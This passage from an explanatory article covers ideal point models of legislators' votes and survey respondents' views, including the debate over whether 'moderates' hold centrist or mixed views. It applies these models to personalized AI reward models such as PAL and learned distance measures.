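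The last risk in the table is serious when subjects have few votes. On a subject with ten votes, Gwen has about a 1 in 6 chance of voting yes five times or fewer. An analyst who estimated her position from those votes alone would conclude she is a moderate or a liberal on that subject. Across 17 such subjects, this would happen about three times. Both methods below therefore pull a person's positions on different subjects toward one another unless the votes are good evidence that they differ.

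### Adjusting a position by issue

Gerrish and Blei keep a general position for each lawmaker and add an adjustment for each of 74 issues. They estimate how much each bill is about each issue by comparing its wording with the wording of bills that the Congressional Research Service had labeled by subject. For a bill that is 60% about health and 40% about taxes, the lawmaker's position is

general position + 0.6 × health adjustment + 0.4 × tax adjustment

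The rest of the model is the standard one. A prior favors small adjustments, so most of a lawmaker's adjustments stay near zero and are large on only a few issues.

This prior also determines what counts as a lawmaker's general position. Because a bill's issue shares always add up to 1, adding a number to the general position and subtracting it from every adjustment leaves the predicted votes unchanged. Suppose a lawmaker is at 1 on taxes, 1 on health and −2 on defense. The analyst could describe this lawmaker as a conservative at 1 with an adjustment of −3 on defense, or as a centrist at 0 with adjustments of 1, 1 and −2. The first description is more probable under the prior because its adjustments total 3 in absolute value instead of 4.

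The adjusted model can be much more accurate than the standard one on particular bills. In 2009–10, the House voted on a resolution praising AmeriCorps, a national service program. The standard model misclassified 31 of the 408 votes, while the adjusted model misclassified one. In the adjusted model, for example, Doc Hastings was more conservative than his fellow Republican Timothy Johnson in general but much more liberal on social issues.

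It also identified Donald Young, an Alaska Republican with an unremarkable general position. Young regularly voted against naming post offices after people, and he was one of only three Republicans who refused to commend National Guard teams for helping farmers in war-torn countries. A model with only an error variance would have made Young look somewhat erratic, although his votes were predictable from the subjects of these bills.

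For Congress as a whole, the improvement was tiny. Gerrish and Blei analyzed about 1.2 million votes from 1999 to 2010 and tested the model on votes hidden from it. In the 2009–10 House, the typical probability it gave to a hidden vote was 92.7%, compared with 92.6% for the standard model. No House or Senate in the period gained more than about 0.3 percentage points. When they shuffled the issues among the bills, the model always predicted worse than with the correct issues, so the small gain depended on the bills' subjects.

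Much of that gain had little to do with mavericks, because the adjustments helped most on procedural votes, where both parties were more united than the members' general positions implied. Paul's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 87.9%, one of the two largest improvements in the House. But these figures are for votes used to fit the model, and even with 74 extra numbers the model still misclassified about one in eight of his votes. Some of Paul's votes may be unpredictable, or the issue labels may not capture the distinctions that mattered to him.

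It is also unclear how far the adjustments measure lawmakers' views on the issues. In preliminary comparisons, Gerrish and Blei found little correlation between the adjustments and outside evidence such as lawmakers' stated positions. Lawmakers may vote differently from what they say, but the adjustments could also reflect party strategy on the particular bills that came up.

### A separate position in each policy area

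In *Multiple Ideal Points*, Moser, Rodríguez and Lofland (2021) let a legislator have separate positions in different policy areas, rather than small adjustments to a single position. They sorted House votes from 1981 to 2016 into 20 policy areas, such as health or defense, and dropped three that had too few votes. Their model sorts the remaining 17 areas into groups for each member, with one position for each group. Members with the same position in all 17 areas are called "stayers", and those with at least two positions are called "movers".

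Scales estimated separately for each area would not be comparable, for the same reason that senators' positions before and after Jeffords's switch were not. At least two members have to stay in the same place to link the scales. Earlier researchers assumed which members these were, whereas Moser and colleagues assume only that enough of them exist, and then estimate who they are. The model measures movement only relative to other members, so if everyone were more conservative on defense than on health by the same amount, it would detect no movement.

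The House of 2009–10 had the fewest movers of the 18 Houses, but 100 of its members, roughly a quarter, probably still had more than one position. Most of the Democratic movers were relative centrists, while most of the Republican movers were to the right of their party. Movers were much more common until the early 1990s. Their number then fell, but rose sharply in 2011–12, possibly because new members from the conservative Tea Party movement were willing to defy their leaders.

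The model of Moser and colleagues gives a member another position only when one position does not fit that member's votes, and different members can split the issues differently. Adding a dimension for everyone would not capture these differences between members. During Barack Obama's presidency, the first dimension of W-NOMINATE accounted for a large and stable share of the voting, while the proportion of stayers, the members with a single position, varied widely.

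Paul is again one of the clearest cases. He was an extreme conservative overall but less conservative on banking, civil rights, government operations and macroeconomics. Gerrish and Blei also found him more liberal on civil rights. For the House in general, though, they found that members hardly deviated from their usual positions on civil rights in 2009–10, while Moser and colleagues found more movement. An analyst should therefore be cautious about naming the issue on which a member is a maverick when only one method supports it.

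A separate position for one subject can also be misleading in the same way as NOMINATE's placement of the Squad. Several very conservative Republicans, including Paul, Jason Chaffetz and Tom McClintock, appeared less conservative on government operations than on other subjects. Moser and colleagues examined these members' histories and concluded that they were probably casting protest votes. The members did vote differently in this area, but their estimated positions made them look more moderate.

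### When a second position depends on the situation

A person's second position may reflect circumstances more than convictions. *Explaining Differences in Voting Patterns Across Voting Domains Using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (Lipman, Moser and Rodriguez, 2023) compares procedural votes with votes on final passage of bills in the House from 1973 to 2014. Its model estimates which members have the same position on both kinds of vote, while also testing 21 possible explanations, including age, race, district and party.

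Membership in the majority party was the most consistent explanation, and a likely predictor in 15 of the 21 Houses. With one exception, majority members' odds of having a single position were between 3 and 435 times as high as minority members' odds. The majority needs its members to vote together on final passage as well as on procedure, while the minority has less reason to enforce discipline. In nine of the Houses, Democrats from more Republican districts were more likely to have two positions.

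These correlations suggest that a member can look like a maverick in one Congress and not in the next without changing their views, but they don't prove that losing the majority would give a particular member a second position.

### One position from several kinds of evidence

Many researchers need a single number that is comparable across politicians, including candidates who have never held office and so have no voting record. Meisels, Huang and Tang therefore look for what different measures have in common in *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026). For House candidates from 2016 to 2024, they combined NOMINATE scores with scores based on campaign donations and scores based on the text of campaign websites.

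The method measures the distance between each pair of candidates in each source. It then searches for one set of positions whose distances match all the sources as closely as possible, after rescaling each source. Candidates needed scores from at least two of the three sources, which left 5,389 observations, each for one candidate in one election year.

The researchers then split each original score into a part that the consensus predicts and a remainder. Suppose a legislator's consensus position corresponds to 0.4 on the NOMINATE scale, but the actual score is −0.1. The remainder of −0.5 means the legislator's votes look more liberal than the other evidence suggests. For a member of the Squad, the remainder could be positive, because protest votes make the member look more conservative, and donations and campaign promises would partly correct this in the consensus.

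Consensus positions are useful because the separate measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Among 516 observations of Democrats with all three scores, more liberal Democrats had more donors when scored by donations but fewer when scored by NOMINATE. Scores based on donations are also a poor choice for studying fundraising, because the same data appear on both sides of the comparison. With consensus positions and a larger sample that included challengers, more liberal Democrats had more donors.

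Agreement between sources doesn't show that they are accurate, and Meisels and colleagues acknowledge that there is rarely a true position to check against. Much of the agreement comes from the difference between the parties. Among Democrats, the donation scores had a correlation of only 0.017 with NOMINATE and just under 0.2 with the consensus positions. The consensus position therefore omits most of what distinguishes Democrats from one another in the donation scores.

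The consensus also treats a maverick's differences between settings as left over. This is reasonable for a study of general ideology, but not for predicting how Paul will vote on a military bill. The analyst needs his position on military issues for that. If there are too few votes to estimate one, the analyst can at least tell from an error variance that his general position is a poor guide.

### A user who is consistent within each topic

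Users of an AI system can be like Hal. Suppose a user picks the longer of two responses 98% of the time when asking about health and 2% of the time when asking for computer code, and asks about each equally often. Overall, this user picks the longer response half the time. A model that uses one number for the user's preference for length will set it to zero and predict a 50% chance of picking the longer response in every pair, although the user has a strong and stable preference on each topic.

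Adding an error variance for each user would not improve the simplest personalized reward models, because doubling a user's error has the same effect as halving every number in the user vector. A short vector can therefore mean that the user has mild preferences, has strong preferences but follows them inconsistently, or has opposite preferences on different topics. In an ideal point model, the developer can estimate the error separately because the cutpoint varies from pair to pair, just as it varies from bill to bill.

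The estimated error variance would still be useful. If the system's predictions for a user are unreliable, it can ask what the user wants or offer two versions of a response. But the developer can't learn from the error variance that this user wants long answers about health.

A reward model can learn preferences that vary by topic if its features depend on the topic. The shared network reads the prompt as well as the response, so it could learn one feature for length in health answers and another for length in code. Whether it does depends on how many users in the training data have preferences that vary like this. A developer can also add the topics explicitly, as Gerrish and Blei did with bills.

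With 74 topics and 20 answers from a user, most topics would have no answers, and estimates on those topics would have to rely on the user's general position. On the other topics, a few answers can change the estimate. Suppose a user's general position is 1, each question has a cutpoint of 0 and a discrimination of 2, and the chances follow the logistic curve. The adjustments have the same prior that Gerrish and Blei used.

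| Answers on one topic that contradict the general position | Estimated position on that topic |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.55 |
| 3 | −0.80 |
| 5 | −1.10 |

Up to four answers that agree with the general position leave the adjustment at exactly zero, and a fifth moves the estimate only to 1.10. This works well for a user like Hal. But a user like Gwen will also give some contradictory answers, and just one of them moves the estimate to the center. To tell these users apart, the developer needs several answers on the same topic, ideally including repeats of the same question.

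Developers also have to be careful about using error variances when training the shared network. In a model like Lauderdale's, unpredictable people's answers count for less when the analyst estimates the items. If some users are unpredictable only because the network lacks a feature for their topic, this weighting reduces the influence of the answers from which the network could learn that feature.

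## American survey respondents: mixed views mistaken for moderate ones

Survey respondents resemble AI users more than legislators do. No party leader presses them to take one side on everything, and they answer fewer questions than legislators cast votes, perhaps 20 to 35 policy questions in one of the larger American political surveys.

Citizens' views are also more loosely connected. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse coined the term constraint for how strongly people's views on different issues are correlated. When constraint is high, you can predict a person's opinion on abortion fairly well from their opinion on taxes. Converse concluded that most Americans did not organize their views along a single liberal–conservative dimension.

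When analysts nevertheless place citizens on such a dimension, the middle is the most common position, unlike in Congress, where there is a gap between the parties, as the political scientist Chris Tausanovitch explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Political moderates are having their moment* (2022). Some people in the middle may prefer moderate policies, while others may hold strong liberal views on some issues and strong conservative views on others. Still others may be clicking through the survey without reading it.

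### A model with three types of people

Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, tried to tell these people apart. The team includes Tausanovitch as well as Anthony Fowler and Jeffrey Lewis, who later developed the model of protest voting. Their model assumes that each respondent belongs to one of three types, and that the type determines the chance of a "yes" to each question:

ideological: P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(x − a)))

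idiosyncratic: P(yes) = λ

inattentive: P(yes) = 1/2

The first formula is the standard ideal point model. In the second, λ varies by question but is the same for all idiosyncratic people. These people have real opinions, but one of their answers doesn't help predict another. Inattentive people answer as if by coin toss. Fowler and colleagues call the first type Downsians, after the political economist Anthony Downs, and the second Conversians, after Converse.

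The model can separate the types because a position on a line permits only certain combinations of answers. Suppose three questions are ordered by how likely ideological people are to give the conservative answer, starting with the least likely. Without noise, an ideological person who gives the conservative answer to one question also gives it to every later one, so only four of the eight possible patterns fit a position on the line. With 20 questions, only 21 of about a million patterns fit.

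Real answers are noisy, so the model estimates how likely each person is to belong to each of the three types. For each type, it multiplies the type's share of the population by the probability that someone of that type would give this person's answers, then compares the three results. It estimates the shares, the question parameters and each person's probable type together, repeatedly updating each using the others.

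Telling mixed views from moderate ones takes many questions. When Fowler and colleagues reran the model on random subsets of a 32-question survey, using only ten questions shifted the estimated shares by up to about 25 percentage points. They therefore used only surveys in which the typical respondent had answered at least 20 questions.

### The case for genuine moderates

Fowler and colleagues used data from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a national survey. They combined its main surveys from 2012 to 2018 with a 2010 module of 133 policy questions given to 1,300 people, for a total of 285,485 respondents. They classified 72.8% as ideological, 20.7% as idiosyncratic and 6.5% as inattentive.

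They then divided the ideological respondents into thirds by position. Fowler and colleagues describe those in the middle third as genuine moderates. If ideological people's views are determined by their positions on the line, this third should hold centrist views on individual issues. The table shows how often each group gave the conservative answer to four questions from the 2016–2018 surveys.

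| Conservative answer | Conservative third | Middle third | Liberal third | Idiosyncratic | Inattentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban late-term abortion | 89% | 63% | 31% | 85% | 42% |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 94% | 48% | 4% | 57% | 50% |
| Leave the Paris climate agreement | 97% | 29% | 1% | 35% | 48% |
| Don't raise the minimum wage | 74% | 20% | 4% | 19% | 39% |

The middle third falls between the liberal and conservative thirds on every question. The idiosyncratic group is nearly as conservative as the conservative third on abortion, but about as liberal as the middle third on the minimum wage.

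The best evidence that the middle third holds centrist views comes from two questions in the 2010 module. One asked whether to abolish the minimum wage, and the other whether to raise it to $15 an hour. A centrist should reject both, and ideological people near the middle were much more likely to do so than anyone else. Idiosyncratic people supported the $15 wage even more often than ideological liberals did.

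Fowler and colleagues also used questions that weren't used to fit the model. They counted an answer as extreme if fewer than 35% of respondents gave it. Ideological moderates gave far fewer extreme answers than liberals or conservatives did. An earlier study by David Broockman found no relation between people's estimated ideology and how often they took extreme positions. Fowler and colleagues suggest that inattentive respondents might explain why the results differ, because they give many extreme answers by chance and an ordinary scale places them in the middle.

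In the article's supplement, *Supplementary Information for "Moderates"*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues applied the model to 9,500 people who took the survey in 2010, 2012 and 2014. Positions in 2012 and 2014 correlated at 0.86 for ideological people and 0.62 for everyone else. They also tested how well different models predicted answers from the 2010 module that had been withheld from fitting. A model with no dimensions gave a person's actual answer a typical probability of 54%. One dimension raised this to 63%, and a second raised it only to 64%.

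According to the article, the chance that a person close to the average position is idiosyncratic is just under one half, so not everyone in the middle is a moderate. But even after removing the likely non-ideologues, Fowler and colleagues found that ideology among the public had a single peak in the middle, unlike in Congress.

Among respondents who switched parties between the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections, 65% were ideological, mostly with moderate scores, and 32% were idiosyncratic. A party can win over many of the ideological switchers by moving to the center if they want centrist policies, but no single move will satisfy them all if they want different things from one another.

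### Why a line fits more people than a point

Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a critique also titled *Moderates*, argue that the model greatly overcounts ideological people. The ideological type can fit a line of answer patterns, from very liberal to very conservative, while the idiosyncratic type can fit only a single point, one pattern, because everyone in it shares the same λ for each question. Someone who is far from both the line and the point will usually be closer to the line because it covers more of the space.

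Suppose a survey has ten economic and ten social questions. Iris gives the conservative answer to nine economic questions and one social question, while Jon gives it to one economic question and nine social ones. A single dimension describes them equally badly. But suppose the idiosyncratic type has been fitted to people like Iris, so that λ, the probability of a conservative answer, is 0.9 on economic questions and 0.1 on social ones. For the ideological type, suppose every question has a cutpoint of 0 and a discrimination of 2, and people's positions follow a standard normal distribution.

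| Type | Share of people | Chance of Iris's exact answers | Chance of Jon's exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological | 72.8% | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 5 million |
| Idiosyncratic | 20.7% | 1 in 670 | 1 in 1.2 quintillion |
| Inattentive | 6.5% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |

After weighting by the shares, the model classifies Iris as almost certainly idiosyncratic and gives Jon a 71% chance of being ideological and a 29% chance of being inattentive. Half of Jon's answers are conservative, so his best-fitting position is exactly in the middle and he counts as a moderate, even though he gave the same side's answer to nine out of ten questions within each subject.

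Adding a fourth type for people like Jon would fix this example, but people can combine their views in many more than two ways. Broockman and Lauderdale point out that sympathy toward Black Americans may shape some people's views on a set of issues, while hostility pushes other people's views on them in the opposite direction. The idiosyncratic type can't fit both groups, even though Converse had such sources of opinion in mind.

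They found the same lopsided pattern in the surveys that Fowler and colleagues had used. When they plotted respondents in two dimensions, the idiosyncratic ones formed a narrow cluster on one side of the line. In almost every year, these respondents were liberal on one set of issues and conservative on another, while the model usually classed people with the opposite combination as ideological. The cluster leaned conservative in some years and liberal in others, so it is unlikely to be a stable group of voters.

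### Testing the model on invented voters

Nobody knows the true types of real respondents, so Broockman and Lauderdale simulated some. Their main simulation had 15 subjects with five questions each, and three populations of 5,000 people. In the first, a person's view on one subject was unrelated to their views on the others. In the second, ideology determined half of the variation in views on each subject, and in the third it determined all of it. By construction, a third of the true views in every population were moderate. Broockman and Lauderdale report how the model classified them:

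| True views | Ideological | Idiosyncratic | Ideological and moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated across subjects | 75% | 25% | 44% |
| Half determined by ideology | 88% | 12% | 24% |
| Fully determined by ideology | 94% | 6% | 18% |

The model classified three quarters of the true non-ideologues as ideological. It was also more than twice as likely to classify non-ideologues as moderates as it was to classify true ideologues that way, although the non-ideologues' views were no more moderate. A person with unrelated views on 15 subjects will usually give a mix of liberal and conservative answers, and the middle of the line fits that mix best.

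The size of this error depends on the survey. If each subject had only one question, a non-ideologue's answers would be unrelated to one another, as the idiosyncratic type assumes, and the model should do well. The model goes wrong when several questions cover the same subject, because the answers to those questions are correlated and only the ideological type, of the three, allows for correlation. The simulation therefore shows that the model can fail badly, but not how many real respondents it misclassified.

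In another test, Broockman and Lauderdale generated artificial respondents whose answers had the same correlations as in each real survey, but who all came from a single population with no types. The model still classed about the same share of them as ideological, so the 73% can't be read as a count of a distinct kind of person.

### What remains of the original case

Fowler and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but they had already addressed part of the objection in their supplement. They acknowledge there that, apart from the few inattentive people, their model is equivalent to a restricted two-dimensional one, with the ideological people on a line and the idiosyncratic people at a point off it. They credit Lauderdale with noticing this.

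Fowler and colleagues then modeled ideological respondents' views with two dimensions instead of one. In the 2010 module, the share of respondents classified as idiosyncratic fell from about 23% to 9%. They take this as a sign that public opinion has more structure than their main estimate suggests. Broockman and Lauderdale reply that a two-dimensional model can fit even more patterns of answers than a one-dimensional model, so it was bound to classify more people as ideological. Both explanations predict the drop, so the drop alone can't show which is right.

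The small gain in held-out prediction from adding a second dimension is weaker evidence for Fowler and colleagues than it looks, because it is compatible both with opinions that are almost one-dimensional and with opinions that have many dimensions. Even if many people were like Iris and Jon, a second dimension would predict their answers much more accurately only if most people's views divided along the same two sets of issues. If views are unrelated across 15 subjects, one more dimension can capture only a small part of what the first one misses.

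The minimum wage result is more convincing, because two questions on the same issue can identify a centrist directly. It suggests that the middle third contains people with centrist views on wages, though it doesn't show that they are also centrists on abortion or climate policy. Fowler and colleagues extended the check to pairs drawn from all 133 questions, but most of those pairs must cover two different issues. A person who sides with the majority on both questions may be a moderate, or may hold a strong liberal view on one issue and a strong conservative view on the other.

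Broockman and Lauderdale emphasize that a single yes-or-no question can never identify a moderate. It only divides people at a cutpoint, so it groups moderates with the extremists on their side of it. In the middle third of respondents, 48% wanted to repeal the Affordable Care Act. That percentage could come from people who are nearly indifferent about repeal, or from two camps with firm and opposite opinions.

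### How much of opinion one dimension explains

Broockman and Lauderdale cite four earlier studies that found much less ideology among the public. Broockman's *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (2016) used standard factor analysis on survey answers. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, used surveys that asked the same people the same questions more than once. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) studied who holds stable ideological views, and Ahler and Broockman (2018), in *The Delegate Paradox*, studied which candidates voters prefer. The studies measured different quantities:

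| Study | Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Broockman | Variation in expressed opinions that one dimension explains | about 30% |
| Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan | Variation in lasting opinions that ideology represents | about 25% |
| Freeder, Lenz and Turney | People who hold stable ideological views | about 20–40% |
| Ahler and Broockman | Voters who prefer a candidate with their general ideology to one who shares their particular mix of views | 30% |
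| Fowler and colleagues | People whose answers fit a line better than either alternative | 73% |

The first two rows are shares of variation and the other three are shares of people, so the figures don't directly contradict one another. Suppose ideology explained 30% of the variation in everyone's answers. A position on the line would still describe most people better than a coin toss or a single shared pattern, and Fowler and colleagues' model could class nearly everyone as ideological. But an analyst who used those positions to infer people's views on particular issues would often be wrong, because 70% of the variation would come from something else.

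Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan found that ideology explains only about a quarter of the variation that lasts from one survey to the next (second row). This also counts against a possible defense of the one-dimensional view, that careless answers hide people's underlying ideology. If carelessness were the main problem, ideology should explain most of the lasting variation.

Broockman also asked voters directly about moderate policies, and on the typical issue only 18% supported one more moderate than both parties' positions. Voters with a mix of liberal and conservative views were no more likely to support one than consistent liberals or conservatives. This is evidence against treating a middle score as a sign of moderate views, though the result depends on which policies the survey offered as moderate.

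### Asking the same question twice

The ideal point model treats any part of a person's answers that their position doesn't explain as noise. Suppose Kim is generally conservative, and on a scale from −3 (most liberal) to 3 the model predicts an answer of 2 on abortion, but Kim answers −1. The difference of −3 could be a real conviction that doesn't fit with Kim's other views, or Kim could have misread the question. The analyst can't tell which from a single survey. A maverick legislator's error variance is ambiguous in the same way.

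If the survey asks again a year later and Kim answers −1 again, the first answer was probably a conviction. If Kim answers 2, it was probably a mistake. The model that Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan used divides each answer into three parts accordingly:

answer = b(x − a) + stable deviation + passing noise

The stable deviation is specific to one person and one question and stays the same over time, while the noise is new each time the person answers. With a single survey, we can observe only their sum.

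With two surveys, the analyst can measure how much of the unexplained variation across the population is stable and how much is noise. For each person and question, the analyst multiplies the unexplained difference in the first survey by the one in the second, then averages the products. Noise is unrelated between surveys, so it cancels out and the average equals the variance of the stable part. Suppose the total variance of the answers is 10, ideology accounts for 2 and the average product is 6. Noise accounts for the remaining 2. Ideology therefore explains 20% of all the variation and 25% of the stable variation, which is 2 out of 8 (2 + 6).

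These proportions also help to interpret the answers of people who responded only once. In this example, three quarters of the unexplained variance is stable, so the best guess is that three quarters of Kim's difference of −3, or −2.25, will last. If the stable part had a variance of 2 and the noise had a variance of 6, the best guess would be only −0.75.

If a person changes their mind between surveys, the method counts the change as noise. It can also count a mistake as a stable opinion, because people may repeat an answer they remember giving or misread the question the same way twice.

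Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan estimated these proportions for the whole population. To judge whether a particular person is ideological, an analyst would need that person's answers to many questions, each asked several times and preferably with moderate options. Broockman and Lauderdale think such a survey is feasible but know of no existing survey that is suitable.

### When a user gets centrist answers on everything

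Suppose Lena uses a chatbot to draft opinion pieces. She wants it to argue for much higher taxes on the rich and much stricter limits on immigration. On a scale where 0 is the center, she is at −2 on taxes and 2 on immigration. A reward model with one political dimension puts her at 0, so the chatbot drafts a case for a slightly higher tax rate and another for a small change to visa rules. She dislikes both drafts, because the first is too far right for her and the second is too far left. Max, who is at 0 on both issues, has the same estimated position and likes both drafts.

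If the system has no information about which side Lena is on, it can write a centrist draft or pick a side at random. Picking a side gives her exactly what she wants half the time and the opposite the other half. Whether the centrist draft is safer depends on how quickly her satisfaction falls as a draft gets further from her view.

| Draft | Average squared distance from what Lena wants | Average satisfaction with a bell curve (width 1, maximum 1) |
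|---|---|---|
| Centrist | 4 | 0.14 |
| A guess at −2 or 2 | 8 | 0.50 |

The centrist draft is the better choice if Lena's utility is quadratic. With bell-shaped utility, which fits legislators better, she would prefer the gamble, because a draft two units away is already nearly worthless to her. Finding out which side she is on would be better than either option.

A few more choices on each issue can do this. Suppose the system offers drafts at −1 and 1, and Lena always picks the nearer one while Max picks at random. With one pair on each of the two issues, Max matches both of Lena's answers a quarter of the time. With three pairs on each, he matches all six only 1 time in 64. A third draft at 0 would separate them even faster, because Max would choose it and Lena wouldn't.

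Repeating a few comparisons would also show how much of users' unusual behavior is stable. A developer would only need to show a sample of users the same pairs again some weeks later to estimate the proportion of noise, and could then use that estimate to set how much weight the system gives a single surprising choice from anyone else. Rewording the pairs slightly would make it harder for users to remember their earlier choices, but some of the differences between their answers would then come from the wording.

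The critique of *Moderates* also applies to developers who sort users into types. Suppose a developer models most users with a shared set of dimensions and puts the rest into one leftover group with a single set of preferences. That group can represent only one kind of unusual user, and the others will end up among the ordinary users, often near the middle. The developer can check for this with Broockman and Lauderdale's method, by generating artificial users who have no types but whose choices are correlated in the same way as the real users' choices. If the model finds the same groups in the artificial data, in about the same proportions, its results on the real data are not evidence that those groups exist.

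## PAL: an ideal point model of what users want from an AI

PAL, short for Pluralistic Alignment, learns a few prototypes from all users' choices and describes each user as a mixture of them. This lets it represent someone who is partly one type and partly another, which a model that sorts people into types can't do. Chen and colleagues built PAL on Coombs's ideal point model, in which people prefer the option nearer their ideal. AI responses don't come laid out on a line, so a developer has to learn what "nearer" means before applying Coombs's model.

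### Learning distance and positions together

A language model can turn any text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that reflects the text's content and style. Straight-line distance between embeddings may not match what people care about. Suppose one response differs from a user's ideal by 2 units in length, and another differs by 1 unit in warmth. With equal weights, the squared distances are 4 and 1, so the second is nearer. If people care nine times as much about warmth, they become 4 and 9, so the first is nearer.

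Canal and colleagues showed how to learn a shared distance measure and each user's ideal point from the same choices. With a single feature of weight m, the squared distance between a response at x and a user at u is

m(x − u)² = mx² − 2mux + mu²

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels when the user compares two. The first term is the same for every user. Only the middle term combines the user with the response, and it depends on the product mu. Canal and colleagues therefore estimate m and v = −2mu, and then solve for u. This makes the distance a linear function of the unknowns, which is much easier to fit. If m is 0, nobody cares about the feature, and we can't tell from choices how much of it a user would like.

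With d features, the shared measure has d(d + 1)/2 unknown numbers, because features can interact, and each user adds d more. In the ideal case, where users report exactly how much nearer one option is than the other, each user must give at least d answers plus an equal share of the d(d + 1)/2. A person studied alone would have to give at least d answers plus all d(d + 1)/2.

Canal and colleagues tested the method on 48 people's choices among 37 colors, which they described by lightness, a red–green scale and a blue–yellow scale. In the ideal case, the minimum is 3 + 6/48, or just over three answers per person, compared with nine for one person alone. The data recorded only which color each person preferred, so the method needed more answers. The learned distance predicted choices much better than straight-line distance in a color space designed to match human perception, and it gave lightness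 by far the most weight.

With fewer than 20 answers per person, a shared measure did slightly better than a separate one for each person. With many answers, the separate measures did better, which suggests that people don't all weigh the three features the same way. A developer with only a few answers from each user still has good reason to use a shared measure.

Predicting choices is easier than recovering positions. Canal and colleagues' guarantee for prediction holds under many kinds of noise, but the one for positions holds only if the model is correct and its response curve is known. It also requires at least d(d + 1)/2 + d + 1 different options, which is 10 for three features and about 296,000 for an embedding of 768 numbers.

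### Two versions of PAL

PAL replaces the separate ideal point for each user with a weighted average of K prototypes. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two prototypes is 30% of the way from the first to the second.

In the first version, PAL-A, a shared network f maps each response, together with its prompt, to a point in the learned space. The user's point is

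a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

where p₁ to p_K are the prototypes and w₁ to w_K are the user's weights. The score is the squared distance between f(response, prompt) and f(a), and a lower score is better. The user's point stays the same for every prompt.

In PAL-B, each prototype is a function that takes the prompt and returns a direction in the space. The user's direction for that prompt is

z(prompt) = w₁g₁(prompt) + w₂g₂(prompt) + … + w_K g_K(prompt)

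and the reward is the inner product f(response)·z(prompt), with z(prompt) in place of the user vector w. A higher reward is better. For a question about a sore knee, the same user's z can point toward detailed responses, and for a question about code it can point toward terse ones.

PAL-B ranks responses to a prompt as an ideal point model would, although it doesn't calculate distances. Chen and colleagues scale f(response) to a length of 1, so its squared distance from z is 1 + |z|² − 2f(response)·z. Only the inner product differs between two responses to the same prompt, which means the response with the higher reward is also nearer to z. PAL-B differs from PAL-A because its ideal point changes with the prompt.

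However, PAL-B gives each user the same weights for every prompt. Suppose one prototype rewards long answers to everything and the other rewards short answers to everything. For a user who wants long answers about health and short ones about code, the best compromise is to weight the two prototypes equally. If their rewards are exact opposites, the model then predicts a 50% chance of the user preferring either response in every pair. A third prototype that rewards long answers about health and short ones about code would fix the problem, but training will produce one only if enough users have that combination of preferences.

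### Training the model and placing a new user

Training starts with random prototypes, random weights for each user and a network whose top layers are also random. The computer then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a small batch of comparisons from the pooled data of all users.
2. For each comparison, mix the prototypes using that user's weights.
3. Score both responses and measure how badly the scores predict the user's choice.
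4. Adjust the network, the prototypes and the weights to reduce the error.

Every user's choices shape the network and the prototypes, but only a user's own choices directly change that user's weights. Chen and colleagues' Tiny versions keep the language model that produces the embeddings frozen and train only a small network on top of it. Their Large versions train the language model too.

For a new user, the developer freezes everything except that user's weights, starts those at random and fits them to the user's answers. With two prototypes, the developer fits only one number, because the second weight is 1 minus the first.

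In PAL-B, a user's reward for a response is the weighted average of the prototypes' rewards. Suppose there are two prototypes, and in every pair the longer response's reward is 3 points higher than the shorter one's under the first prototype and 3 points lower under the second. For a user with weight w on the first prototype, the longer response's reward minus the shorter one's is 3w − 3(1 − w) = 6w − 3. The table shows the best-fitting weight after ten answers, using the logistic curve.

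| Times the user picked the longer response | Weight on the "long" prototype | Predicted chance of picking the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 8 of 10 | 0.73 | 80% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.87 | 90% |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 95% |

In the last row the estimate stops at the prototype, so the limits on the weights act as a prior. Because of these limits, the model also can't represent a user whose preference for length is stronger than that of the most extreme prototype.

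### How many answers each user must give

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the number of answers needed from each user grows with the number of prototypes K and no longer with the size of the embedding, D. Their theorem limits how much worse the fitted model predicts than the best model of the same form. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit for N users who each give m answers is

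√((D² + KD + KN) / (Nm))

For Canal and colleagues' model, where every user has a separate ideal point, the corresponding limit is √((D² + DN) / (Nm)). To keep either limit constant, m must grow in proportion to the rest of the fraction. The table shows the rest of the fraction for two prototypes and an embedding of 768 numbers, the size in one of Chen and colleagues' experiments. The figures are useful only for comparison, because the omitted constants would change the actual number of answers.

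| Users in training | A separate ideal point for each user | A mixture of two prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,750 | 59,138 |
| 1,000 | 1,358 | 593 |
| 100,000 | 774 | 7.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 769 | 2.6 |

With ten users, the prototypes barely reduce the number of answers each user must give, because those ten must still supply all the information about the shared distance measure. Once the number of users, N, is about as large as D², here roughly 590,000, each user's share of that information is small, and each needs to give only enough answers to fit their own weights.

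A second theorem covers new users. Its bound is the sum of two terms, about √((D² + DK²)/N) and about √(K/m), where N is the number of users who took part in training and m is the number of answers the new user gives. If too few users took part in training, the theorem doesn't guarantee that more answers from the new user will make up for it.

Both theorems apply to PAL-A with a linear mapping, and they assume that the responses in each pair are drawn at random from all directions in the space. But chatbots usually offer two rather similar responses to the same prompt. The theorems also compare PAL with the best possible model with K prototypes. If no mixture of K prototypes describes a user well, the predictions for that user can be poor even when the limit is close to zero.

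Chen and colleagues simulated 100 users, each located exactly at one of three true prototypes in a plane, to show what can happen when a model learns too few prototypes. Accuracy was 72% with one learned prototype, 84% with two and 91% with three. When the model learned two, the first landed near a true prototype and the second landed between the other two true prototypes, where it represented neither group well. In another simulation, users were spread between the three true prototypes, and the two learned prototypes landed near two of the true ones, leaving the third unrepresented.

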